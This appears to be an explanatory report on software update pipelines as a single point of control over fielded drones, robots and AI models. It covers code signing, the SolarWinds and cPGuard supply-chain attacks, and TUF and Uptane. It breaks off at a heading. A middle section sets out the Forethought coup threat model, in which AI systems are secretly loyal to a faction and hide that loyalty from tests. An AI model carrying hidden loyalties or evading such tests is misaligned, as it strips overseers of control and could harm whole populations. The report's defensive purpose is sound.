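# Software updates as a single point of control over deployed AI systems

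## What an update pipeline is and why control of it matters

A software update is a change to the programs or data on a machine after its maker has delivered it. Phones and laptops receive updates every few weeks, and increasingly so do drones, ground robots, police equipment and the AI models that armed forces use. Equipment or software that its operators already use is called a fielded system. An update pipeline carries a change from its developer to fielded systems through building, testing, signing, distribution, installation and later renewal. The update authority is the person or body whose approval a system requires before it accepts a change.

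Makers need this channel to fix faults, close security holes and adapt equipment to new conditions. Whoever controls it may also be able to change a thousand networked drones by publishing one file, whereas sabotaging older weapons such as rifles requires handling each one.

### From the author to the machine

The US Navy has a documented pipeline, Project AMMO, for updating the target-recognition models on its mine-hunting underwater drones. These models are programs trained on example recordings to search sonar data for suspicious shapes, and sailors then review the images. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that the Navy had cut the time it needs to deploy a new model from six months to less than a week.

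The pipeline begins when engineers gather new recordings, people label what the recordings show, and the engineers train the model on the result. The Navy retrains often because a mine on a sandy seabed looks different from one among rocks or debris. The engineers, the labellers and whoever supplies the data can all influence the model at this stage. A labeller who consistently marks one type of vehicle as harmless can cause the finished model to miss it.

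At the build step, a server combines the trained model with ordinary code into a package that the drone's computer can run. The people who administer that server can change the package, and so can the suppliers of the tools on it. There may be many such suppliers. ExecutiveBiz lists five companies whose software the Navy uses to modify, track and redeploy its models. One of them, Domino Data Lab, hosts its platform in the part of Amazon's cloud that serves the US government. In the SolarWinds compromise, discovered in 2020, intruders altered a product at the build step, before its maker signed it.

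Testers then run the package against recorded data, in simulation and on a few real drones. They decide what counts as a pass, and a manager may have the power to waive a test when time is short. Skipping this step can do damage even when nobody means harm. In July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed millions of Windows computers within hours.

The next step is code signing, which lets a drone check where a file came from without trusting the network that carried it. First, a hash function reduces the file to a short fingerprint, the hash, which changes if any part of the file changes. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 256-bit hash whatever the file's size. The signer then combines the hash with a private key, a secret number, to produce the signature. Every drone carries the matching public key, which can check signatures but not create them.

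An RSA signature with small numbers shows how this works. Suppose the public key is n = 33 and e = 3, the private key is d = 7, and the file's hash is h = 4.

- The signer computes s = h^d mod n, the remainder on dividing 4^7 = 16,384 by 33. That gives s = 16, which travels with the file.
- The drone computes s^e mod n, the remainder on dividing 16^3 = 4,096 by 33. That gives 4.
- The drone also hashes the file it received. If it gets 4, it installs the file. If someone has altered the file on the way and the hash is now 5, the numbers differ and the drone rejects it.

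Real keys use an n of 600 digits or more, because anyone who can split n into its prime factors (here 3 and 11) can work out d. An outsider without the private key therefore has to replace the public key on the drone or find a flaw in the program that does the checking. The holder of the private key doesn't have to do either. The holder may be one employee, a committee, or a server that automatically signs whatever the build step produces.

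Distribution is the delivery of the update to the machine. The Navy sends models to its drones by remote link when the drones surface, and Latent AI, another of the five vendors, advertises that it can deliver such updates over the air. The people who run the servers and the radio or satellite links cannot change a signed file without breaking the signature, but they can delay it, block it, or deliver it to only some units.

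To install an update, the drone checks its signature, stores the new version and restarts. The crew can refuse or postpone the update only if the designers built in that option.

Renewal is easy to forget because it happens after the update works. Certificates and licences run out, support contracts end, and a recognition model becomes less useful as an enemy changes its equipment. Renewal is handled by people who don't touch the code, such as contracting officers, licensing departments and regulators. The AI firm Domino won $16.5 million for work that included retraining the Navy's models, according to Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025). A year later, it won a contract worth up to $100 million for software that can teach drones to identify new types of mines within days, according to Reuters' *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino* (2026).

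### What an update to an AI system may contain

An update to a conventional program replaces code. An update to an AI system can leave all the code alone and still change what the system does, through any of these:

- Model weights are the numbers, often millions or billions of them, that training produces and that determine which output follows from which input.
- Instructions are standing text that a developer or operator places ahead of every request to a language model, for example to set its role or to rank the people whose orders it should follow.
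- Filters are separate checks that block certain inputs before they reach the model, or certain outputs before they reach the user.
- Thresholds are cut-off scores: a detector that flags only objects scoring above 0.9 will flag many more, false alarms included, if someone lowers the cut-off to 0.6.
- Tool permissions list what the system may do beyond producing text or labels, such as searching a police database, steering a camera or sending commands to another machine.

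Some updates are much easier to review than others. A reviewer can see a changed threshold as a single number, but has to infer the effects of changed weights from tests, because nobody can read a weights file line by line.

### Altering, disabling and withholding

Control of a pipeline confers three separate powers over a fleet, and different people may hold them.

Altering means making machines do something new. It is the hardest of the three because the altered system still has to work, and the change has to get past the testers and the signature check.

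Disabling means making machines stop or work worse. It takes less skill, because a broken file is enough, and a revoked licence or severed connection may be too. In their 2021 essay *Vulnerabilities in Weapons Systems*, Bruce Schneier and Tarah Wheeler thought this the likelier danger in a cyberwar. They expected that many targeting systems "could simply turn off and not turn back on again", not that an attacker would turn guns on the White House.

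Withholding means declining to send, or forbidding others to send, an update that machines need. This power is easy to overlook because the equipment is not affected immediately, but a recent American case shows why it matters. In December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which authorises radio equipment in the United States, added foreign-made drones to its list of equipment that poses a security risk. Rules that the agency had revised two months earlier barred changes to listed equipment, including equipment already in use. According to the FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Extension and Expansion of Waiver* (2026), the two measures together would have prohibited even security patches for drones that Americans already owned. The agency waived the prohibition in January 2026 and in May extended the waiver to at least 1 January 2029.

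Many operators had feared that the listing would eventually turn thousands of working aircraft into outdated, unsupported hardware, according to DroneDJ's *DJI, Autel drones cleared for firmware updates until 2029* (2026). Although the FCC held no signing key and owned none of the drones, it could have frozen their software at its last version and left any flaws discovered later unpatched. The owners' protection against that is a waiver that runs until 2029.

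### How far forces take remote updates today

Remote updating of armed robots is already routine in at least one war. DevDroid, a Ukrainian company, makes ground robots that carry supplies, evacuate the wounded and in some versions mount a machine gun or grenade launcher. RBC-Ukraine's *NATO impressed by Ukrainian combat robots, praise their key battlefield edge* (2026) relays a Business Insider interview in which company staff said they update the robots' software remotely every few weeks and can push some fixes almost at once. They said they can also try a new feature with one military unit and roll it out to all systems within a week.

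Ukraine's army received nearly 15,000 ground robots from various makers in 2025, according to NV's *How Ukrainian ground robots fight, deliver weapons, and save lives* (2026), an interview with DevDroid's chief executive, Yurii Poritskyi. Ukrainian ground robots carried out more than 25,000 missions in August 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*.

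These machines are mostly remote-controlled vehicles, though. Poritskyi said up to 80% of their missions are logistics. In the engagement he described to NV, in December 2025, an operator more than a kilometre away watched a Russian armoured vehicle on a screen and opened fire himself. According to the Lowy Institute, DevDroid has added AI that helps operators spot people at longer range. A software update of August 2026 lets a robot drive a preset route through a tunnel or forest where it has no signal, then hand control back, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Украинские НРК научили передавать голосовые сообщения и давать двустороннюю связь*. An intruder who captured DevDroid's update channel today might stall the robots or corrupt what their operators see, but would still need people at the controls to use the robots in combat.

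### Why a coup has needed many people

The political argument for worrying about update channels starts from how coups work. In a military coup, officers seize power with troops. In an executive coup, a sitting head of state removes the checks on their power one by one. Both have depended on many people cooperating.

In the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Forethought researcher Tom Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain how coups succeed. Soldiers do not want to fight one another, so each wants to join the winning side and judges which side that is by what the others seem to be doing. Plotters therefore seize radio stations and key buildings to make the outcome look settled. If soldiers believe this, a minority can prevail over a majority that would have preferred the old government. A plot collapses when enough soldiers expect one another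 to refuse, and Davidson thinks this expectation is why military coups are so rare in mature democracies.

Robots that replaced soldiers would have no such expectations. Their conduct would depend on their software, and therefore on whoever could change it. Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar develop this argument in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) and identify three risk factors. First, AI systems that replace staff and soldiers could be openly loyal to one leader. Second, they could be secretly loyal to a particular person or group. Third, a few people could gain exclusive access to AI that is far better than everyone else's at weapons design, strategy and hacking.

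From these the three authors derive four ways to stage a coup with military AI, and the update pipeline bears on them unequally.

A flawed command structure would let one person get robots to carry out an unlawful order. Designers might build in the flaw from the start, perhaps because a head of state insists on obedience as commander-in-chief, but an update could also introduce it later by changing instructions that rank the law above the leader. Secretly loyal systems would wait for an order from someone outside the chain of command. Forethought worries mainly about a company's own AI passing such loyalties on to later generations of models, and an update that sends new weights to a fielded fleet would be one way to introduce them. Hackers could seize some systems and switch off others, and an update server is an obvious target because so many machines install what it sends. The remaining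 path, a rapid and secret build-up of new robots, requires no access to existing forces, so even a perfectly secure update pipeline would not prevent it.

All of this assumes AI far more capable than the systems of 2025, as Forethought acknowledges. Forethought also judges that military systems were not yet autonomous or widespread enough for hacking them to enable a coup. Critics can add that armies buy cautiously and would be unlikely to field robots without testing whom they obey. Forethought replies that competition between states, or a war, could rush deployment, and that a test may miss a hidden loyalty designed to evade it. The strength of that reply depends on forecasts of AI progress that nobody can settle now.

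The power to disable depends less on those forecasts. Davidson told AXRP that a plotter with 10% of forces could succeed if the other 90% did nothing. He was speaking of AI systems that default to inaction in a crisis, but a bad update can also disable vehicles, radios and drones that people still operate, so loyal troops who want to resist may be unable to.

Governments have long guarded against coups by counterbalancing, which means dividing armed force among rival bodies so that none can seize power alone. Saddam Hussein's Iraq, for instance, kept a Republican Guard alongside the regular army. Forethought recommends an equivalent for military AI, with distributed command and more than one supplier. But forces under separate commanders are not independent if their machines share a component, supplier or key through which one failure can reach them all. Such a dependency can easily arise,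 as it has with Droid Box, a control unit made by the Ukrainian company DevDroid. Droid Box handles communications, steering and weapon modules, and DevDroid offers it to other manufacturers as a common standard, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian company develops universal operating system for ground drones* (2025). TechUkraine's *DevDroid Unveils Droid Box* names four robots in service that already run on it. A shared unit makes sense for a country that needs thousands of robots quickly, but a hostile change to Droid Box could reach all four models, even if rival commands operated them.

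## How the SolarWinds attackers altered a signed update

In 2020, thousands of organisations, including many US federal agencies and Fortune 500 companies, used Orion, a network monitoring program made by SolarWinds of Austin, Texas. Intruders broke into SolarWinds and hid a backdoor (a concealed way into a computer) in Orion's updates at the build step, before the company signed and delivered them. SolarWinds said it had not independently verified the intruders' identity. In April 2021 the US government blamed Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, the SVR, according to the Belfer Center's *A review of our current cyber incident response*.

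### Over a year of preparation

According to SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*, the intruders had stolen login details and had been studying the company's development systems and email for at least nine months before October 2019, which puts them inside by January of that year. In January 2021, SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST* had dated the earliest suspicious activity to September 2019, but the company had moved the date back by May 2021. SolarWinds believes the intruders also copied source code for Orion and other products. It could not establish how they first got in, but thought the most likely routes were an unknown flaw in another company's product, bulk password guessing, or tricking an employee, for example with a phishing email.

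In October 2019 the intruders tried out their method by altering an Orion update, which SolarWinds shipped without noticing the changes. Sandin and Wise, who analysed the attack for the security firm Infoblox, report that another firm, ReversingLabs, found that the altered files held no backdoor and served to test whether anyone would detect them.

The version of the tool that inserted the real backdoor dates from 20 February 2020. SolarWinds released altered versions of Orion from March to June. In June the intruders, still undetected, removed their code from the company's systems.

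### What SUNSPOT did

Investigators named the tool SUNSPOT. SolarWinds had brought in CrowdStrike, the security firm behind the faulty update of July 2024, to help, and the firm analysed a copy from a build server. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* explains that the tool monitored the server for the start of an Orion build. It then replaced one source file with a version that contained the backdoor before the file reached the compiler, the program that turns source code into a file that computers can run.

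Most of SUNSPOT's refinements served to keep the build running normally. It first checked that the file it was about to replace was the version the attackers expected, because a mismatch could have made the build fail and prompted developers to investigate. The attackers also suppressed compiler warnings that their added code might have triggered. Once the build had finished, SUNSPOT restored the original file, so developers who later looked at the source code would have found nothing wrong.

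SolarWinds then signed the compiled file as it would any other release, so the intruders never needed the private key. In terms of the earlier example with small numbers, the file's hash was already 5 when it reached the signing step, so the company signed 5, each customer's computer calculated 5, and the check passed.

### How the backdoor stayed hidden at customers

FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020), the report that made the attack public, describes how the backdoor, called SUNBURST, behaved after installation. It did nothing for 12 to 14 days, with the exact delay chosen at random. It then ran only on machines that belonged to an organisation's managed network, and it stayed inactive if the network's name suggested a test laboratory or SolarWinds itself. It also looked for antivirus and analysis tools, waited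 and tried again later if it found certain ones, and switched off some security services.

SUNBURST contacted the attackers' servers only after these checks, and it disguised the traffic as the usage reports that Orion normally sends to SolarWinds. Its first messages contained the name of the victim's network in coded form, which let the attackers choose which victims to pursue. They loaded further tools onto the networks they chose. Microsoft's *Deep dive into the Solorigate second stage activation* (2021) found that the attackers took care to keep those tools separate from SUNBURST to avoid detection. FireEye found that they mostly used internet addresses in the victim's own country, and that they removed their backdoors once they could log in remotely with stolen credentials.

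### How many customers it reached

SolarWinds told the US Securities and Exchange Commission in December 2020 that about 33,000 customers used Orion and that fewer than 18,000 of them might have installed an altered version, as KrebsOnSecurity (2020), a security news site, reported. SolarWinds later said that the 18,000 figure counts downloads, although many reports had given it as the number of victims. According to the company, some customers never installed the update, and others installed it on servers without internet access, where the backdoor, SUNBURST, could not reach its controllers. SolarWinds said the attackers hacked fewer than 100 customers through SUNBURST, or less than 0.6% of the downloads.

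SolarWinds had an obvious interest in a low figure, and it extrapolated from a sample of internet lookup records, but the government's findings also support a low figure. In January 2021, CISA (2021), the federal cybersecurity agency, published a joint statement by US agencies that put the number of affected customers at about 18,000 and said that "a much smaller number" had suffered further intrusion. By then the agencies had identified fewer than ten victims within the US government. These included major departments. KrebsOnSecurity (2021) listed Commerce, Energy, Justice and the Treasury among the places where investigators had found one of the attackers' later tools.

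This selectivity is a problem for anyone who runs a fleet, because operators often judge an update by whether others have had trouble with it. More than 17,000 organisations could truthfully have reported no trouble with the SolarWinds update. An altered update for drones could likewise go to every unit and act in only one.

### Discovery, and an off switch

SolarWinds later identified two customer support cases that it thought might have been related to the backdoor. It had investigated one with the customer and two outside security companies, and the other arose in November 2020. Neither case led to the backdoor, which was found in December.

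The security company FireEye discovered the attack after realising that someone had breached its own systems. One of its executives alerted SolarWinds' chief executive on Saturday 12 December 2020, according to SolarWinds' filings, which Board Cybersecurity's *2020-12-14 SolarWinds Corp Cybersecurity Incident* (2020) reproduces. FireEye published its report the next day, about nine months after the first altered updates went out.

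Defenders then used a stop condition that the attackers had built into SUNBURST to shut down copies of it. The backdoor regularly looked up an internet name that the attackers controlled, to learn the numerical address of the server it should contact. If the address fell within certain ranges, the backdoor shut down and would not run again. FireEye, Microsoft and GoDaddy, the company that handled the name's registration, took over the name and set it to return such an address, as KrebsOnSecurity (2020) reported. Copies that were still looking up the name would then shut down, even on networks whose owners did not yet know they were infected.

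In this case, the deployed system that was disabled remotely was the attackers' own software. The off switch worked because every copy depended on one domain name, so it did not close the other ways in that FireEye warned the attackers had quickly set up in the networks they cared about.

### What the ordinary defences would have caught

In code review, a colleague reads each change before it is added to the repository, the shared store of source code. SolarWinds found that the intruders had never modified its repository, so even a perfect reviewer would not have seen the backdoor. Review might have caught it if a dishonest employee, or an intruder with an employee's login, had submitted it as an ordinary change.

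A check on the build would have worked better. SolarWinds now builds its software in three separate environments, each with its own login details, and compares the results. An intruder would have to make the same alteration in all three to go unnoticed. But one company still runs all three, so this protects less against someone senior enough to direct the people in charge of each. Reproducible builds, which produce an identical file every time from the same source, would let outsiders make the comparison too.

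The signature would have exposed a file swapped on the download site, but here it gave customers a reason to trust the backdoor.

Customers who tried the update in a laboratory for a week would have seen a normal program, because the backdoor delayed its activity and checked for test networks. The same delay can defeat a staged rollout whose first group runs the update for only a few days. Longer tests on a realistic network might have exposed the backdoor if somebody had been watching for unfamiliar outgoing connections. Cutting off Orion's internet access would have stopped the spying, since the backdoor needed instructions from outside. That precaution would be much weaker against sabotage, because code meant to stop a machine can carry its own trigger, such as a date, and work without outside contact.

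Prompt patching, usually the first thing that security advisers recommend, made matters worse here. The backdoor reached customers who installed Orion's updates as they appeared in the spring of 2020, but not those who neglected them. The advice is still sound in general, because most updates fix vulnerabilities that attackers already know about, and SolarWinds had no quicker way than an update to send out its repair in December. It offered the repair to all the customers it believed the attack had affected, including those whose support contracts had lapsed, but they had to accept it from the same company whose build system the attackers had compromised.

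### Espionage with the means to sabotage

The US agencies judged the operation to be "an intelligence gathering effort", and the published investigations describe surveillance and theft but no attack that shut down a customer's network. The case is therefore direct evidence that someone who controls updates can alter deployed software, but only indirect evidence that they can disable it.

There is fairly strong indirect evidence that the attackers could have damaged the servers they controlled. According to FireEye, SUNBURST accepted commands to restart a computer, end running programs, delete files and disable services. The backdoor used some of this ability on a small scale to disable security services that might have exposed it. But nobody knows how many servers the attackers could have brought down at once, or how fast the owners would have recovered. Attackers who wanted to keep spying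 had good reason not to test this, since an outage could have led to their discovery.

The case also provides little evidence of how well an intruder could alter a weapon. Orion was office software on ordinary servers, and adding a backdoor is easier than making a drone choose different targets and still pass its tests. SUNSPOT does show that the intruders had learned the product well enough to change it without breaking it, which took them more than a year from outside. Someone who already administered the build server could have skipped most of that work.

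### A faster attack in 2026

An attack on cPGuard, a security program for web-hosting servers, shows that an intruder needs much less time when not trying to hide. On 2 November 2026 an intruder put fake updates into the online storage that cPGuard's maker, OPSShield, uses to distribute new versions. Over the next 70 minutes or so, about 2,950 customers' servers installed and ran them with full administrator rights, according to Help Net Security's *Poisoned cPGuard update hits thousands of web hosting servers* (2026). The fake update was a short script that copied hashed passwords, login keys and cloud storage keys, and left a hidden way back in.

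About ten hours passed between the intruder's first probe and the fake update. The day before the attack, the intruder had signed up as a customer under a false name and installed a free trial to study how the program communicated with OPSShield's licensing system. OPSShield infers from the speed of the attack that the intruder used AI tools, which can read unfamiliar code and write custom programs in hours instead of weeks, but the company may be wrong.

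The two attacks entered the update pipeline at different points. The SolarWinds intruders altered the build and then had to wait for the company to sign and publish it. The cPGuard intruder used a key to upload directly to the distribution system, and OPSShield did not yet know how they had obtained it. A signature can stop this second kind of attack if customers' machines require one and the intruder cannot reach the signing key.

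The SolarWinds and cPGuard attackers also used their access differently. The altered Orion updates reached about six times as many customers as the fake cPGuard update and stayed hidden for months, but the attackers exploited fewer than one in a hundred of those customers. The fake cPGuard update immediately stole from every server that ran it. Acting this quickly is a drawback for a thief, because victims who notice can change their passwords. But someone who wanted to disable a police or military fleet on a particular night might not mind if its owners found out an hour later.

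OPSShield could at least repair the damage through the same update channel, by revoking the stolen key and releasing a clean update that removed the backdoor. Attackers can block such repairs too. In January 2026, users of the antivirus product eScan received malicious updates through its maker's own update system, allegedly signed with a compromised certificate. The malware stopped affected computers from receiving further updates, according to Infosecurity Magazine. If that happened to a fleet of robots, technicians might have to repair them one at a time.

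## What a signature on an update proves

The computers that installed the altered Orion update could check its signature, and the signature was genuine. A drone or police robot can check the hash and signature of an update in the same way, and a careful design adds two more checks:

- The drone confirms that the key behind the signature is entitled to approve updates. The maker installs a root public key at the factory, and the holder of the root private key signs a list of the keys that may sign updates. The drone follows this chain from the file to the update key, and from there to the root key. The root key can then stay in a safe until the maker needs it to replace an update key.
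- It compares the update's version number with that of the version it already runs, and refuses anything older. An old version still has a valid signature, but it may also have a flaw that an attacker knows how to exploit.

If all these checks succeed, someone with access to an authorised private key signed these exact bytes. The bytes may still be dangerous, as when SolarWinds unknowingly signed the backdoor. A thief with a copy of the key, or an engineer under threat, can make the same signature as a willing employee, and the drone installs the file in every case.

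### One key for a whole fleet

Most update systems rely on a single signing key, according to the specification of TUF (The Update Framework), an open design for protecting update channels. A single key lets the maker test and sign one file for every machine of a given model. It also means that an attacker does not have to persuade, deceive or rob more people to compromise a larger fleet. Giving each machine its own key changes little if one server stores all the private keys.

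A worse mistake is to put the secret itself in every machine. AHA!'s *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), a disclosure by a group of security researchers, describes this flaw in robots made by the Chinese company Unitree. AHA! notes that police and military users in the United States and Europe have these robots. The robots accept any correctly encrypted update, but the encryption depends on constants that many robots share and that anyone can extract from their software. The scheme is symmetric, meaning the same key locks and unlocks a file, so anyone with the constants can produce an update that the robots will accept as Unitree's own. With a real signature, taking a robot apart would yield only the public key, which cannot be used to sign updates.

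AHA! believes that the flaw affects all of Unitree's current models. An altered update could permanently destroy a robot or plant a backdoor that survives later updates. But an attacker first needs special access to the robot, and AHA! knew of no public method for inserting an altered update without the owner's knowledge. INCIBE (2026), Spain's national cybersecurity institute, included the same limit in its notice. AHA! warned that the flaw would be much more useful to someone who also had access to the update process, because they could then change robots in the field at will.

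Unitree had already had trouble with shared keys. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reported a flaw in the Bluetooth link that owners use to connect a robot to Wi-Fi. That link also relied on keys stored in the robots' software, and an attack through it could spread on its own to other robots within range.

AHA! did not warn Unitree before publishing, because of what it called the company's past hostility to such reports. It suggested that Unitree introduce proper signatures. These would shut out thieves and hobbyists, but only Unitree could then change the robots, so a police department would depend more on the company.

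### The Update Framework

TUF addresses the problem of the single key by dividing update approval among four roles, each with its own keys. A role can also require signatures from several keys. TUF's development began in late 2009, after Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel found security flaws in all the popular programs for installing software on Linux.

- The root role signs the list of keys that belong to each role. If someone steals a lesser key, the root holders issue a new list without it, and devices stop trusting the stolen key once they receive that list. TUF recommends keeping root keys offline, where an intruder on the network cannot reach them.
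- The targets role signs a list of the update files, with the hash and size of each. An attacker who takes over the download server therefore cannot substitute another file, or send an endless one that fills the device's storage. The targets holders can also delegate part of their power, for instance by letting a camera supplier sign camera software and nothing else.
- The snapshot role signs a record of the current version of every targets list. This blocks a mix-and-match attack, in which an attacker combines genuine files from different dates, such as March's steering software with June's motor software, that were never meant to run together.
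- The timestamp role signs a short statement containing the hash of the latest snapshot and an expiry date. An automated server renews it often, which limits how long an attacker can hide the existence of a new update.

Suppose a drone runs version 12 of its software, and the maker has just released version 13 to close a security hole. An attacker who controls the radio link could try a rollback attack by sending version 11, whose signature is still valid. The drone refuses it because the version numbers in the signed lists may not go down. This rule also applies to the maker, so if version 13 turns out to be faulty, the maker has to release the old code again as version 14.

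The attacker could instead try a freeze attack, answering every request with the old signed statement that version 12 is the latest. If that statement expires after a day, the drone will then detect a problem. But it still won't have version 13, because a signature can't guarantee delivery over a blocked link. TUF stops the update attempt, reports a possible freeze, and leaves the next step to the device's designers. That decision is hard for a drone that spends weeks out of contact, because the drone can't distinguish a long mission from an attack. The drone also needs a trustworthy clock, or the attacker can turn back the time so that the old statement still appears valid.

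An attacker with stolen keys can also raise the version numbers instead of lowering them. If the drone accepts a list numbered a million, it will reject the maker's next genuine list as too old. TUF lets devices recover from this fast-forward attack by having them discard their stored snapshot and timestamp records once the root holders have replaced the keys for those roles.

The timestamp key is used to sign so often that it has to stay online, which makes it the easiest key to steal. TUF therefore gives it so little power that a thief with only that key could delay an update but could not get a device to install malicious software. TUF's *Roles and metadata* explains that the snapshot role has separate keys partly so that they can stay offline.

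A new list of root keys is valid only if enough holders from both the old list and the new one have signed it. This stops outsiders from appointing themselves, but it also lets existing holders choose their successors. A government that wanted to remove an uncooperative group of root holders would need their signatures, or would have to replace the root key on each machine by hand. If attackers obtain enough root keys, TUF's advice is to assume that the attackers have taken over the machines, because safe recovery is "nearly impossible".

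Adopting TUF therefore doesn't guarantee that control of a fleet is divided. The specification allows one key to fill every role, though it describes this as insecure, so anyone assessing a fleet has to find out who holds the keys.

### Two repositories for vehicles

A modern vehicle contains many small computers that control parts such as the brakes and door locks, and some are too weak to perform all of TUF's checks. The maker also needs to send different software to different vehicles. Uptane, a version of TUF for vehicles, therefore uses two repositories, which are servers that store software and signed lists.

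The Image repository holds all approved software. People manage it, sign its lists of software with offline keys, and update it perhaps once or twice a month. The Director repository is mostly automatic. It looks up a vehicle in a database, works out which software that vehicle needs, and immediately signs an instruction with online keys.

The vehicle's main computer compares the signed lists from both repositories and installs a file only if they give the same hash and length. An intruder who takes over the Director can issue instructions only for software already in the Image repository, but could still withhold updates or choose genuine versions that do not work together. Uptane recommends including release numbers and hardware types in both lists, which prevents an intruder from choosing old versions or software for the wrong part.

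Less powerful computers in the vehicle may check only the Director's signature and depend on the main computer to make the full comparison. An attacker who hacked both the main computer and the Director could bypass their checks. Uptane's deployment guide treats stealing keys from the Image repository as much more serious than hacking the Director, because the thief could approve malicious software.

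Having two sets of keys makes an intruder's job harder, but it does not stop the manufacturer's management from misusing its power, because both sets normally belong to the manufacturer. Uptane recommends that the manufacturer keep the main keys of both repositories, although suppliers may hold keys for their own parts. Uptane's designers say it could also suit military ground vehicles and autonomous aircraft. In those uses, the two repositories could belong to separate bodies.

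Uptane also does not cover an attack on the build system or malicious code in a package the maker trusts. If an update were altered the way Orion was, it would enter the Image repository as approved software, and the two lists would match.

### Comparing builds and logging releases

To catch such an alteration, someone has to compare the finished file with its source code, which a reproducible build makes possible. The maker removes anything that varies from one build to the next, such as the date and the name of the build server, and records the exact version of every tool. Other people can then build the same source code and compare their file's hash with the one the maker signed. If malware such as SUNSPOT replaced a source file during the maker's build, the hashes would differ.

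The outsiders need the source code, which weapons makers do not publish, so auditors with security clearance would have to do the work. They would miss a backdoor that was already in the source code, because every build would include it. They would also miss a corrupted compiler if they all used it.

Reproducible builds also do not reveal who received which file. A maker could publish an honest update and send another, with an equally valid signature, to one police department's robots. A transparency log makes this harder to hide. It is a public list of signed releases that anyone can add to and nobody can quietly change. Devices refuse any update that is not on the list, so the maker would have to list the special update for the robots to install it, and auditors could then see a release that the maker never announced. The maker can also watch the list for releases it did not make, which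 would mean somebody had stolen its key.

A device can check that an entry is in the log without downloading the whole log. Suppose there are four entries, a, b, c and d. The log's operator computes the hash of each, then combines the hashes of a and b into a new hash x, those of c and d into y, and x and y into r. To prove that c is in the log, the operator sends the device x and the hash of d. The device computes the hash of c, combines it with the hash of d to get y, then combines x with y. If the result is r, c is in the log. Changing any entry would change r. For a log with a million entries, such a proof needs only about 20 hashes.

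A dishonest operator could still keep a separate log for one target, with its own value of r, so independent witnesses need to compare the values of r that different devices receive.

A log alone would not have exposed the altered Orion update, because SolarWinds sent it openly to its customers as an ordinary release. A log also does not block installation, so if robots install a file as soon as it is logged, auditors may discover a problem after the robots have acted on it. A compulsory wait between logging and installation would give auditors time to object, but it would also delay urgent repairs. Armed forces might resist publishing even hashes, since an enemy could learn something from the number and timing of releases.

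### Signing AI models

A signature works on an AI model the same way it does on any other file, because model weights are also bytes. Reproducible builds are harder for models, because the equivalent of building a program from source is retraining the model from the same data, which rarely gives identical weights.

Training usually starts from random numbers and takes the examples in random order. Engineers can record and repeat those choices, but the hardware introduces differences of its own. Computers round their results, so the order of additions can matter, and chips that do thousands of calculations at once may not add in the same order each time. With three significant digits, for example, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010. Over millions of steps, such differences can spread through the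 weights. An auditor who retrained a model and got a different hash would not know whether sabotage or rounding had caused the difference. They would also need the training data and, for a large model, a lot of money.

Auditors can still repeat the steps after training, such as packaging the weights for a particular drone, if the engineers make those steps reproducible. Otherwise they have to test the model's behaviour, and a signature is no evidence that the model is loyal.

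Model signing has only recently become organised. In April 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny et al., 2025) announced the first stable version of a tool that can sign models of any type and size. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, runs the project, and Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer helped develop it. According to Google (2025), users can check that a model is exactly the one its developers made. This check matters because, as OpenSSF points out, the team that trains a large model is often not the team that deploys it.

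The tool accepts ordinary key pairs and certificates, and it also works with Sigstore, an open system for signing software. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that Sigstore records each signing in a public transparency log called Rekor and spares developers from managing their own keys. Users instead check which account signed the model and which service authenticated that account, as the commands in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* show. Anyone who controls the account can sign, so guarding keys does little for an organisation that neglects its login system.

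OpenSSF also turned the method into a standard, the OpenSSF Model Signing specification. Its contributors include Google, Meta, Microsoft, Intel and IBM, but adoption has gone less far than that list suggests:

- NVIDIA has signed every model of its own in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*.
- IBM publishes signatures for its Granite models, but describes the feature as experimental and warns that it may change.
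- Google's Kaggle, a site where developers share models, worked on a prototype with OpenSSF that signs a model automatically when its author uploads it. Such a signature is good evidence of which account uploaded the file, but weaker evidence that a person deliberately approved it.

In March 2026, OpenSSF (2026) announced new working groups on recording a model's history and on checking its integrity on graphics chips. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) reported that in April many public collections of models still offered little cryptographic assurance about where a model came from or who had modified it. Hugging Face, one of the largest collections, had more than two million models.

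Cisco's toolkit is for users who have no signature to check. It compares two models and estimates whether one derives from the other, first from their design and then, if that is inconclusive, from patterns in their weights. Some of these patterns survive fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, so the toolkit helps to catch a supplier who passes off someone else's model as their own. It is little use against sabotage, because a model fine-tuned to misbehave would still match the original.

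## Requiring several people to sign an update

A maker can require several people to approve an update, to guard against one signer being bribed, coerced or robbed. There are three main ways to do this.

- **Separate signatures.** Each holder has a complete key of their own, and the device installs an update only if it finds enough valid signatures, say three from a list of five. TUF works this way. Anyone can see afterwards who approved the update, but the device needs software that can count signatures.
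- **A split key.** There is one key, cut into shares. Enough holders bring their shares together, and a computer rebuilds the key and signs. The device sees an ordinary signature. While the computer is signing, however, the whole key is in its memory, and whoever controls that computer can copy the key and never need the holders again.
- **Threshold signing.** Each holder uses their share to compute part of a signature, and the parts combine into an ordinary one. No computer rebuilds the key.

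The RSA example from the start of the report shows how threshold signing is possible. The private key was 7, the hash was 4, and the signature was 16, the remainder on dividing 4^7 by 33. Suppose one holder has the number 3 and another has 4, which add up to 7. The first computes 4^3 = 64, which leaves 31 when divided by 33. The second computes 4^4 = 256, which leaves 25. Multiplying the two remainders gives 31 × 25 = 775, which leaves 16, the same signature, and neither holder had to reveal their number. But both holders must take part every time, and letting any three of five holders sign takes more mathematics.

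### Shamir's scheme

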